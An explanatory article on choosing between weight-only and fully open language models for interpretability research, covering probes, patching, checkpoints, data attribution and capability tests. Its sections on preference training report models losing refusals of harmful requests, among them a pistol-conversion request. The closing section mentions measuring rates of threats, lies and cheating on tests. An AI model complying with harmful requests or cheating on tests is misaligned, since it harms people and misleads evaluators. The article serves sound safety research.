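# Choosing between widely used weight-only models and fully open models for interpretability research

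## Weight-only models, fully open models and the disagreement over which to study

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers specify how the network learns but not what it learns, which is what interpretability research tries to find out. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the network and relates it to the model's behaviour, rather than judging the model by its outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work from the perspective of AI safety, because a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere.

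Many interpretability researchers study Llama (from Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) or Gemma (Google). These models are capable and popular, but their developers publish the finished model without the data or the full process that produced it. Others study Pythia or Olmo, which have usually been weaker but whose developers publish nearly everything. Researchers disagree about which is the better choice, and the disagreement is about what exactly a developer can release and what a researcher can do with it.

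### What is inside a model

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with "7B" in its name has roughly seven billion of them. To process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to update the lists, and the final step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The lists are called the model's activations, and unlike the weights, they change with each prompt.

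The 7B model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has 36 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers after each layer. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces nearly 15 million numbers, counting only these lists.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in text, using about 22 trillion tokens for that 7B model. The K2 Team then trains on more carefully chosen text, which it calls "mid-training". The objective is still prediction, so it counts as pretraining here. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, a checking program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. A model that has had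 only pretraining is called a base model, and it continues text rather than answering questions. Many developers publish both the base model and the post-trained one.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point during training. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. A finding that holds in two runs that differ only in seed is less likely to be an accident of one run.

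Researchers study activations in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run, to test whether that activation causes a behaviour. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model generates text, to shift the output, for instance towards a more cheerful tone.

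All of these methods need the weights, because researchers can't see or change the activations without them, but none strictly needs the training data. Training a sparse autoencoder requires running a lot of text through the model, but it doesn't have to be the text the model was trained on.

### The ladder of release

Chat access is the most limited form of access to a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. Researchers can't do mechanistic work on such a system. Even conclusions drawn from its outputs are unreliable, because hidden instructions, filters or a web search may have shaped the answer, and because the provider can change the system at any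 time. The paper cites a test of telling prime numbers from other numbers, on which the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored very differently from the releases of three months earlier, with gaps as large as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the comparison.

Publishing the final weights removes these obstacles by giving the researcher a model that does not change, with its full output probabilities and all its activations. If the developer keeps the training data and the full training process private, the model is weight-only. Many writers call such models "open-weight", but Michaelov and colleagues apply that term to any model with downloadable weights and enough code to run it, including Pythia. They say such access is "sometimes" enough for mechanistic interpretability, since some questions also require the data or the training code.

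Llama, Qwen and Gemma are all weight-only models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) list Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B as open-weight models in *Instella*, a report on a fully open model from the chip maker AMD. They note that most open-weight releases leave the data and training recipes undisclosed or proprietary.

A developer could also publish checkpoints but withhold the training data. A researcher could then see that a mechanism appeared between two checkpoints without knowing what data the model was trained on in between. Few model families are released this way, and none of the six that matter most here is. BLOOM, a multilingual family from 2022, came close for a while. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports eight checkpoints for BLOOM, whose training corpus was not yet public when training of the Pythia models began.

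A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Later releases followed the example of Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates. On each version of the data, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints for every model: one before training started, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. They also published a script that rebuilds the exact sequence of training batches, so a researcher can look up what text a model was trained on at any step.

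The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first Olmo models, with 1B and 7B parameters, in 2024. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, complained in his newsletter, Interconnects (2024), that Llama and Mistral did not disclose the data used for pretraining or for later tuning on human preferences. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) extended the approach to what it calls the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind a model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presented a set of small models meant as a modern successor to Pythia. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon, the largest of the fully open families below, on 3 September 2026.

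| Release | Developer | Date | Sizes (parameters) | What the public can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 2024 | 3B, among others | Final weights |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2024 | 2B, among others | Final weights |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 4B, 8B and 32B, among others | Final weights |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | April 2023 | Eight sizes, 70M to 12B | Everything, with 154 checkpoints per model |
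| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | 7B and 32B | Everything |
| Olmicro | Ai2 | November 2026 | Five sizes, 275M to 2.7B | Everything, with 1,707 checkpoints in all |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | September 2026 | Six sizes, 0.9B to 375B | Everything, with 380 checkpoints in all |

Fully open releases do not always include everything. The K2 Team published its pretraining data, but for the later stages it mostly provides software that regenerates the data. The files may also arrive after the weights. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* the day after the launch that the promised training data were still missing.

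A model's openness does not depend on its architecture. For its 7B model, the K2 Team copied the number of layers, the width and the arrangement of attention heads from Qwen3-8B. A researcher can therefore download two models of nearly the same shape, of which only the K2 Team's comes with its training history.

### The two positions

Those who favour widely used models hold that interpretability matters because of what capable systems do, so its findings should concern such systems. Much of the motivation comes from Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering toward work that it can check on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems in today's models. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that real examples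 of once-hypothetical safety concerns are starting to appear, and that he wants interpretability to help people judge whether to worry. Supporters have two further reasons to choose models such as Llama or Qwen. The first is the capability threshold, the level of ability below which a model does not show a behaviour reliably enough to analyse. A researcher who looks for the mechanism of long-range planning in a model that cannot plan will find nothing, or will find something else and mislabel it. The second is deployment relevance, meaning how far a finding applies to systems that people use. A result about Qwen already concerns software that many people run, whereas a result about Pythia needs an additional argument, which may fail, that the same mechanism exists in the models people care about.

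Those who favour fully open models want to explain why a model came to behave as it does. Patching can locate a component that causes a behaviour in a finished model, but it does not show how the component got there. The training text may have been full of examples, post-training may have added it, or a run with another seed might never have produced it. To decide between such explanations, a researcher needs scientific control, the ability to hold everything fixed except the factor under test. Biderman and colleagues demonstrated this on gender bias by repeating the last 7% of Pythia models' training, and in a separate experiment the last 21%, with most of the masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. Bias fell on a benchmark designed to measure it. Because only the data had changed, the experiment supports a causal claim about the data. Nobody outside Alibaba could run the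 equivalent on Qwen, whose training data are undisclosed. Undisclosed data also make simpler claims harder to check. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly audit a weight-only model for contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in the training data, so an apparent skill may be recall.

Each argument is sound but supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates sometimes draw. The first favours capable models, so it favours weight-only models only as long as they are the most capable ones available to download. The K2 Team reports that its 375B model ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four open-weight models of about the same date. If this self-reported result holds up, a researcher with enough hardware could have much of the capability and the training history too. Qwen's popularity also doesn't settle deployment relevance,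 because researchers would still need to show that a finding about Qwen applies to ChatGPT or Claude.

The argument for studying models with a known training history applies to claims about how a model's behavior or internal structure arose. Much interpretability research makes no such claim. A team that wants a probe to flag dangerous requests to a particular model mostly needs to know whether the probe works on that model. A model with a complete training history may also be too small to show the effect being studied. In another Pythia experiment, Biderman and colleagues asked whether models do better on tasks whose key terms appear often in the training text. A correlation emerged only after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. A researcher who studied only the smaller Pythia models would have concluded that term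 frequency hardly matters, even with all their data and every checkpoint.

### Choosing for one study and choosing for a field

This disagreement is heated largely because people conflate which model suits a particular study with how interpretability researchers as a group should divide their effort.

For a single study, the choice depends mostly on the claim the researchers want to make. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) contrasts two kinds of study. A study of whether mechanisms develop in the same way across random seeds might use Pythia, which includes runs with different seeds. A study of whether a component has the same position, or the same relationship to other components, in different models would not necessarily need pretraining checkpoints, so using Llama has little disadvantage.

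No single study can settle how to divide effort between the two kinds of model. Barez and colleagues sort the field into six research orientations, including pragmatic work on immediate safety measures and developmental work on how capabilities form. Developmental work depends on checkpoints, which they describe as still difficult to obtain. They call the allocation of resources among the orientations an open, non-technical challenge. That seems right, because the answer depends on how soon one expects to need working safeguards and how much one would give up now for an understanding that may come late or not at all. Technical experts can disagree about both without either side being wrong about neural networks.

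Confusing which model suits one study with which models the field should study leads to mistakes on both sides. A reviewer may have good reason to believe that the field leans too heavily on a few commercial families, but that is no ground for rejecting a steering study on Qwen whose claims are about Qwen. Qwen may also be a good choice for that study, but this doesn't show that the field can do without fully open models. If a hundred teams each make the same sensible choice, hardly anyone is left to study how mechanisms form during training.

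Existing language models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because organisations build them to serve particular research or commercial interests. A mechanism found in Llama, Qwen and Gemma might be general to language models or might result from practices their developers share. Telling these apart would take more models trained under controlled conditions, which, according to the 2025 paper on generalizability, would probably require large-scale coordination between institutions.

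## Matching the research question to what the developer has released

Researchers often choose a model first and find out later which claims it can support. It is safer to start from the claim, work out what test could disprove it, and then look for a model whose developer has released the files that test requires. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the model. "Qwen3-8B has an internal direction that tracks whether a request is harmful" is one claim. "Preference training gave Qwen3-8B that direction" is another, even if the same plot seems to support both.
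2. Describe a result that would refute the sentence. If a probe fails on new requests, the claim that the direction exists is in trouble. If a copy of the model from before preference training already has the direction, the claim about preference training is wrong.
3. List the files that the test needs, and check that the developer has published them for the right size, version and stage of training. A family can be more open at one stage than at another, as K2 Horizon is with its pretraining data.
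4. If a file is missing, weaken the claim, change the model or produce the missing piece.

Most claims in interpretability papers fall into five kinds. In the table, "it" means whatever the researchers found inside the model, such as a direction, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens).

| Claim | Final weights | Checkpoints | Training data | Training code | Extra seeds |
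|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists in this model | Needed | Not needed | Useful for ruling out memorised test items | Not needed | Not needed |
| It causes a behaviour of this model | Needed | Not needed | Useful for ruling out memorised test items | Not needed | Not needed |
| It arose at a certain stage of training | Needed | Needed, from before and after the stage | Useful for explaining the change | Useful for matching checkpoints to text | Needed only if the claim covers other runs |
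| Certain training data produced it | Needed | Needed, as a starting point for retraining | Needed | Needed | Useful for separating the data's effect from chance |
| It would appear in other training runs | Needed, for every run | Needed only for claims about timing | Needed if researchers must train the extra runs | Needed if researchers must train the extra runs | Needed |

"Needed" here means needed for a direct test. Researchers can often gather weaker evidence with less, for instance by correlating a model's behavior with counts from its training data, without retraining the model.

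### Claims that the final weights can support

Michaelov and colleagues reach a similar division by asking what a researcher loses with a closed system such as ChatGPT. They describe a versioning problem (the system may change or disappear), a credit assignment problem (the answer may come from a part of the product other than the language model) and an information restriction problem (the researcher sees only text). Downloadable weights largely remove all three problems.

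They then rate both kinds of access against six research goals. A closed system is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to generate solutions that people can check by other means, such as mathematical proofs. It is enough "only in principle" for evaluating a model, comparing models or interpreting a model from its behaviour, because the provider would first have to solve some of the problems above. Downloadable weights are enough for all five goals. For mechanistic interpretability, they rate closed systems "no" and downloadable weights "sometimes".

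Whether the weights alone are enough for a mechanistic study depends on the claim being tested. They are enough to show that a mechanism exists in the model or causes a behaviour, but not for most claims about when it arose, what data produced it or whether another training run would have it.

Showing that a model represents a property and showing that the representation affects its output require different tests. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but the model may never use that information. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations, by patching or steering, and see whether the output changes. Both tests can be run on a downloaded model, so having only the weights is not a reason to stop at the probe.

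Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for papers that make general claims about language models is stricter than the table on one point. For a study that explains why a model responds as it does to a given input, they call for enough information about the model's design, including its training data, to rule out confounds. Read literally, this would disqualify Llama and Qwen from most mechanistic work, which seems too strong. In a patching experiment, researchers hold everything fixed except one activation, so no fact about the training data could overturn the finding that this activation affects that output. The data could, however, show that the researchers misdescribed what the activation does. For example, they might report that some attention heads add numbers when the heads actually retrieve sums that the model memorised during training.

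### Repeating an analysis and repeating a training run

People use "reproducible" in two senses. One is that researchers can repeat each other's analysis, since two people who download the same weights and run the same prompts through the same software should get nearly the same activations. But Michaelov and colleagues point out that hardware, software versions and quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory) can all change a model's behaviour, and that a developer can update or remove a downloadable model. They recommend reporting the hardware and software setup, including any quantization, noting where and when one downloaded the model, and keeping a copy where resources allow.

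Repeating an analysis on the same model can expose a bug, a badly chosen set of prompts or a statistical error, but it can't show whether the finding was an accident of training. Even if fifty papers find the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, they have all examined the product of one training run.

Repeating a training run takes the data in its original order, the code, the settings and enough computing power. Few academic groups could afford to repeat the pretraining of a model with billions of parameters, even with all the files. Researchers more often repeat part of a run by loading a checkpoint, changing one thing and continuing training, as the Pythia team did when it changed the pronouns in the last part of its data. Post-training stages take the least computing power to repeat, which is one reason so many studies that trace behaviour to data concern post-training.

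Ai2 designed Olmicro partly to let researchers rerun only a portion of training. They can branch from a checkpoint to try a different training recipe, or compare design choices under matched conditions. But all branches from a checkpoint share the same random starting weights and training up to that point, so comparing them can't show whether a result came from an accident early in training.

### Claims about when something arose

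To show that a change happened between two points in training, a researcher needs a checkpoint from each. Some weight-only releases include both the base model and the post-trained one, which is enough to check whether a feature was present before post-training. If it wasn't, researchers usually can't tell which part of post-training added it, because the developer hasn't released the checkpoints in between.

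With Olmo 3, researchers can study the effect of each training stage separately. *Where do LLM values come from* evaluated the 7B Instruct model after pretraining, after each of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning. Judged by how often the model refused, the base model was unsafe, both rounds of supervised fine-tuning made it safer, and preference training made it less safe. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown a gain in safety but missed the loss during preference training. The evaluation needed only checkpoints, but without using the training data it could not identify which preference examples made the model less safe.

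The spacing of checkpoints matters as much as their number. Attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding token form in Pythia models after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Pythia's early checkpoints are close enough together to show this happening. In a study of facts in Olmo, discussed below, the earliest checkpoint came after 41 billion tokens of training, which was early enough for that study's question but would have been far too late to see these heads form.

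### Tracing lost refusals to preference examples

Claims about training data require the most released material to test. The fullest examples of such tests study how preference training made Olmo less safe. A preference dataset pairs each prompt with a chosen response and a rejected one. Ai2 trains on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Ai2 publishes both the dataset and the checkpoints from before and after this training.

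In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied Olmo 2 7B. They found that after DPO, the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after DPO. Because the release included the preference data, they could also investigate which of the 378,000 preference pairs were responsible.

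They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. For each request, they ran both responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's average. They averaged these differences to get a vector representing the change in behaviour. They then computed the same kind of difference for every training pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely each difference aligned with this vector. The pairs near the top included ones in which the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response declined.

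A ranking of this kind is only a hypothesis about the cause, so Xiao and Aranguri tested it by editing the data and repeating DPO from the earlier checkpoint. They measured harmful responses on 120 held-out prompts from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or needless refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut the rate by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Removing the data from the four worst of the twenty language models that had generated the dataset cut it by 84%. Overall, the probe did better than a language model that read and scored the pairs and better than a method based on training gradients, but both did better than the probe when the team removed only a small number of pairs.

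The experiment used the released preference data, the checkpoints from before and after DPO, and a recipe for repeating the DPO stage. The researchers found the change in the second checkpoint, identified possible causes in the data, and showed by retraining that those causes mattered. A researcher who noticed a loss of refusals in Qwen or Llama could not have gone on to trace it to the training data.

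In the larger follow-up, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues aimed to predict what preference training would do before running it. They used Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers, and ran the autoencoder over both responses in each pair. After grouping the pairs by topic, they looked for clusters of features that were more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. If the chosen responses on a topic contain fewer features related to refusal than the rejected ones, DPO should make the model refuse less on that topic.

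They then ran DPO and compared the predictions with the actual changes in the model's responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes across feature clusters (R² = 0.9). A finer version of the method, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58, and many of those kinds made up about 0.1% of the data. The team used Dolci prompts for this check, so the figures apply to prompts like those in training.

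One prediction was that the model would become more compliant with unsafe requests, and it did. Before DPO, it refused to explain how someone might make a pistol fully automatic, a request framed as research for a thriller. After DPO, it complied. Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of refusals on standard benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in Olmo 3 7B and 32B. For the 70B model they used an older Ai2 preference dataset.

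Of the several remedies tested, changing the reward worked most consistently. In theory, the optimal model after preference training multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for that response and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. If the reward is a sum of parts, one for each concept that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, each part contributes a separate factor to the probability. Training on r′ = r − λs can then cancel an unwanted part, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign strengthens a concept instead, which raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's gains in general ability.

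The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, and the method does worse where they are not. When the team targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, other formatting habits usually changed too.

Ai2 (2026) describes this research as an investigation of Olmo, and two of the four models in the safety comparison were Olmo models. But most of the detailed work was on Llama-3.1-8B, which is weight-only. That choice was reasonable, because testing a claim about preference data requires the data and a model on which researchers can run preference training themselves. The starting weights can come from a weight-only model. The result applies to the model the researchers trained and does not show how Meta's own post-training shaped Llama's behavior.

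Having data from more than one training stage can help explain why a fix fails. The team found that training on Dolci led the model to write strange fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. They filtered those examples out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They think the earlier stage had already caused the behavior and that preference training amplified it through related examples. If Ai2 had published only the preference data, the team could not have looked for the earlier cause.

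Refusals may also be an unusually easy case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tried similar methods on a scaled-down version of Olmo's supervised fine-tuning, with 25,000 examples. The researchers scored each example for how likely it was to contribute to a behaviour, removed the top scorers, retrained, and compared the result with removing examples at random. Many broad behaviours still appeared even when they trained only on coding or only on reasoning examples. Their best guess is that no small group of examples teaches such behaviours, and that fine-tuning draws them out by shifting the model into the role of an assistant. Refusal was the main exception. So finding training examples that look like a behaviour doesn't show that they produced it, and a researcher with the complete data would still need the means to retrain the model to find out.

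### Counting facts in pretraining data

Pretraining is much harder to repeat, so studies of it tend to rely on comparison. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why models store some facts in a simple form but not others.

Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a language model represents Miles Davis in its middle layers as a list of numbers, s, and by the last layer has another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations, one matrix W and one vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for nearly every pair, such as a musician and an instrument. Researchers call such a relation linearly represented. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples, using the derivative of o with respect to s. They then tested the estimate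 causally by editing the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should predict "guitar". They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

All of this needs only weights. They needed the training data to compare the scores with how often each subject and its object had appeared together in pretraining. They used two early Olmo models, with 1B and 7B parameters, and GPT-J, an older 6B model trained, like Pythia, on the Pile. For Olmo they had the corpus and tools for rebuilding the exact training batches, so they could count how often the pairs had appeared in training by each of eight checkpoints. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. For GPT-J they lacked the batches and could only count over the whole corpus, which limited them to the finished model.

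In the Olmo models, the causal score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, against 0.66 with the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 with the object's. Linear representations formed consistently once a relation's subject-object pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for Olmo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for Olmo 1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by the earliest checkpoint tested, at 41 billion tokens, were very likely to be linear already.

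In the early checkpoints, barely trained models already represented the most frequent relations linearly. This makes it unlikely that common facts become linear only late in training, as the model grows more capable in general. The finished model alone could not have ruled out that explanation. But the evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with some facts made rarer. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the variety of sentences in which they appear. The study therefore supports the claim that frequency predicts linear representation, but only suggests that frequency causes it.

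The result also helps people who study weight-only models. Given a few examples, Olmo 7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causal edits worked only 44% of the time, and stars appeared with their constellations in the training data only about 21 times on average. So Llama may still know a rare fact even if a researcher finds no linear representation of it.

Merullo and colleagues also used a model's internals to estimate how often a term had appeared in its training data. They fitted a statistical model on Olmo, where they knew the counts, and applied it to GPT-J as if its data were undisclosed. It predicted how often an object had appeared to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, against 42% using only GPT-J's output probabilities and 31% for guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to Olmo, the figure was 49%, only a little better than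 the 41% for guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. For "Princess Diana", which appeared 27,094 times, the method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The method may give a rough idea of whether an undisclosed corpus covered some subject, but it can't replace the corpus.

### Tracing reasoning to kinds of text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), a team led by Georgia Tech researchers, studied which parts of the 7B Olmo 3 model's pretraining corpus support social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. Their approach, a middle way between correlation and full retraining, used influence functions, which estimate how much one training document shaped the model's answer to one question. The corpus has about 1.26 billion documents,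 so the team sampled 5.68 million, less than half a percent, spread over 576 categories of topic and format (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026). They added up each category's influence on four benchmarks, two of reasoning and two of knowledge.

Unlike its answers on the other three benchmarks, Olmo's answers on the social reasoning benchmark drew unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. But its knowledge of social science drew on much the same expository writing as its knowledge of science and technology.

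Influence functions give estimates, so the team checked them by making Olmo "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category, using further training meant to undo their effect. The social reasoning score fell further than when Olmo unlearned random documents from the same category. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team intervened and had a control. It is weaker than retraining without the documents because unlearning changes a model that was already trained on them and may have other effects.

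Influence estimates can show how a document affected a model's training only if the model trained on that document. Researchers therefore can't rely on a common shortcut with weight-only models, which is to run the method on a public corpus and assume that the undisclosed training data resembles it. The estimates would describe how the model responds to the public documents, but would not show that it learned anything from them.

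### Claims about other training runs

Every study so far examined one run of each model. Whether its findings would hold in another run is a separate claim, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, is mostly about what such a claim could mean. The positions of heads within a layer are arbitrary, so nobody should expect the third head of layer 5 to do the same job in two runs. Trott proposes five respects in which a mechanism might be the same across models:

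- function: some component in each model does the same job;
- development: it appears at a similar point in training;
- position: it sits at a similar depth;
- relation: it works with other components in the same way;
- configuration: it occupies a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

A researcher who writes "we expect this mechanism in other models" should say whether they mean that other trained models contain the mechanism or that it develops in the same way during training, because only the claim about development calls for checkpoints.

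Trott tested the development and position of heads that attend to the preceding token. He used nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These come from PolyPythias, which extends Pythia with repeat runs that differ only in seed. At 16 checkpoints per run, he gave each model sentences from ten short stories and measured how much each head attended to the previous token. He did all of this on a laptop.

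In nearly every run the heads appeared at around step 1,000, and the curves for different seeds of the same model size correlated at 0.99 on average. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' position was less regular than their timing. In the 14M model they ended up in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, so someone who studied a single run would have reported a layer that might not have held under a second seed.

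This is a modest test because Trott chose a simple type of head that he expected to find everywhere, and he measured where the heads attend without checking what they contribute to the model's predictions. He presents it as a lower bound, since if findings about these heads did not carry over between seeds, findings about more complex mechanisms would be unlikely to. The result does not show that findings about complex mechanisms do carry over.

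Demanding evidence across runs may seem impractical, because most developers release neither seeds nor checkpoints. Trott grants the difficulty but argues that the question is no less important for a field that hopes to find general mechanisms. He adds that researchers already have some options, including Pythia and Olmo 2, and that a study need only address the respects that it makes claims about. His argument is convincing about what researchers may conclude, but it gives less practical help, because the repeat runs he used stop at 410 million parameters. The term-frequency effect that the Pythia team reported appeared only in models at least seven times as large, so for many behaviours there are no repeat runs to check.

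Researchers who study larger models have two partial substitutes for repeated training runs. The first is to look for the mechanism in several families, such as Llama, Qwen and Olmo. Finding it in all of them is evidence that it doesn't depend on one run. If some lack it, researchers can't tell which difference mattered, because the families differ in data, architecture and seed at once. The second is to repeat only the stage being studied. For example, a team can run its own DPO on a downloaded model with several seeds and report how much the results vary, even if the developer has published only one run. That variation covers only the repeated stage, since all the resulting models inherit the same pretraining.

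## Testing whether a model is capable enough

Checkpoints, training data and repeat runs are of little use if the model can't do what the researcher wants to explain, so it is worth testing the ability before looking at any activations. The test needs only the weights, some prompts and a little arithmetic, but researchers can easily misread the result because a model may pass for reasons unrelated to the ability.

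### How a weak model misleads

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model judges which of two cities has more people, and the model answers 55% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would give 50%. If the model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.55,

so s = 0.10. The model solves 10% of the questions, and lucky guesses supply the other 45 percentage points. Only 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, of its correct answers reflect the ability.

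Researchers commonly discard the questions a model gets wrong and run activation patching on the rest. In this case, more than four in five of the remaining questions would be lucky guesses, so the average result would mostly reflect how the model guesses. For a task with k options and accuracy a, the share of questions the model solves without guessing is s = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), and the share of correct answers that reflect the ability is s/a.

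| Options | Accuracy | Questions solved | Correct answers that reflect the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 69% | 90% |

Asking each question in several versions, with the order of the cities swapped and the wording changed, removes many lucky guesses. If the researcher uses four versions and keeps only questions that the model gets right in all of them, a question the model only guesses on is kept one time in sixteen. At 55% accuracy, this raises the share of kept questions that reflect the ability from 18% to 64%.

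All of this assumes that the model guesses at random, and real models often don't. The model might pick the city whose name it has seen more often, which is usually the bigger one. It could then score 80% without comparing populations, and it would give the same answers however the researcher worded the question. Patching would find a clean, causal mechanism for recognising famous names, which the researcher would report as a mechanism for comparing populations. The formula doesn't account for this, but the researcher can detect it with a control set of pairs in which the less famous city is larger. If accuracy on those pairs falls below 50%, the model was relying on fame.

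A model that fails outright misleads in another way. In a typical patching experiment, the researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on a corrupted one, with one detail changed. The score for a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it restores:

(patched − corrupted)/(original − corrupted).

A patching experiment can measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, as a difference in log-probability. In a capable model, the gap in this preference between the original and altered prompts might be 6, so a patch that shifts the preference by 0.1 restores less than 2% of the gap. If the model barely tells the prompts apart and the gap is 0.3, the same shift restores a third of it, so noise can look like an important component. Negative results are also less informative in a weak model. If the model can't compare populations, a probe that finds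 no trace of population adds little to what the accuracy score already suggested.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A base model may know the answer but continue the text in some other way, so it helps to put a few solved examples in the prompt. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at low reasoning effort and 58 at maximum effort. Many patching studies examine a model that answers immediately, with no written reasoning. For those studies, the researcher should also measure accuracy without reasoning, because a leaderboard score earned after thousands of tokens of reasoning is weak evidence of what the model can do without it.

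### How many trials a test needs

A model that guesses at random on 100 two-choice questions gets 55 or more right about 18% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs nearly 800 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a true accuracy of 55% from guessing.

For behaviours such as threats, lies or attempts to cheat on a test, there is no right answer to score, and the researcher measures only how often they occur. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.01. So a researcher who sees no occurrence in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no occurrence, the bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials.

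The trials must be independent. Thirty prompts with ten samples each give 300 outputs, but if the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, the evidence is closer to that from thirty trials. If the behaviour never appears, that only bounds its rate below about 10%. If the software always picks the most probable token, repeating a prompt adds no evidence. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

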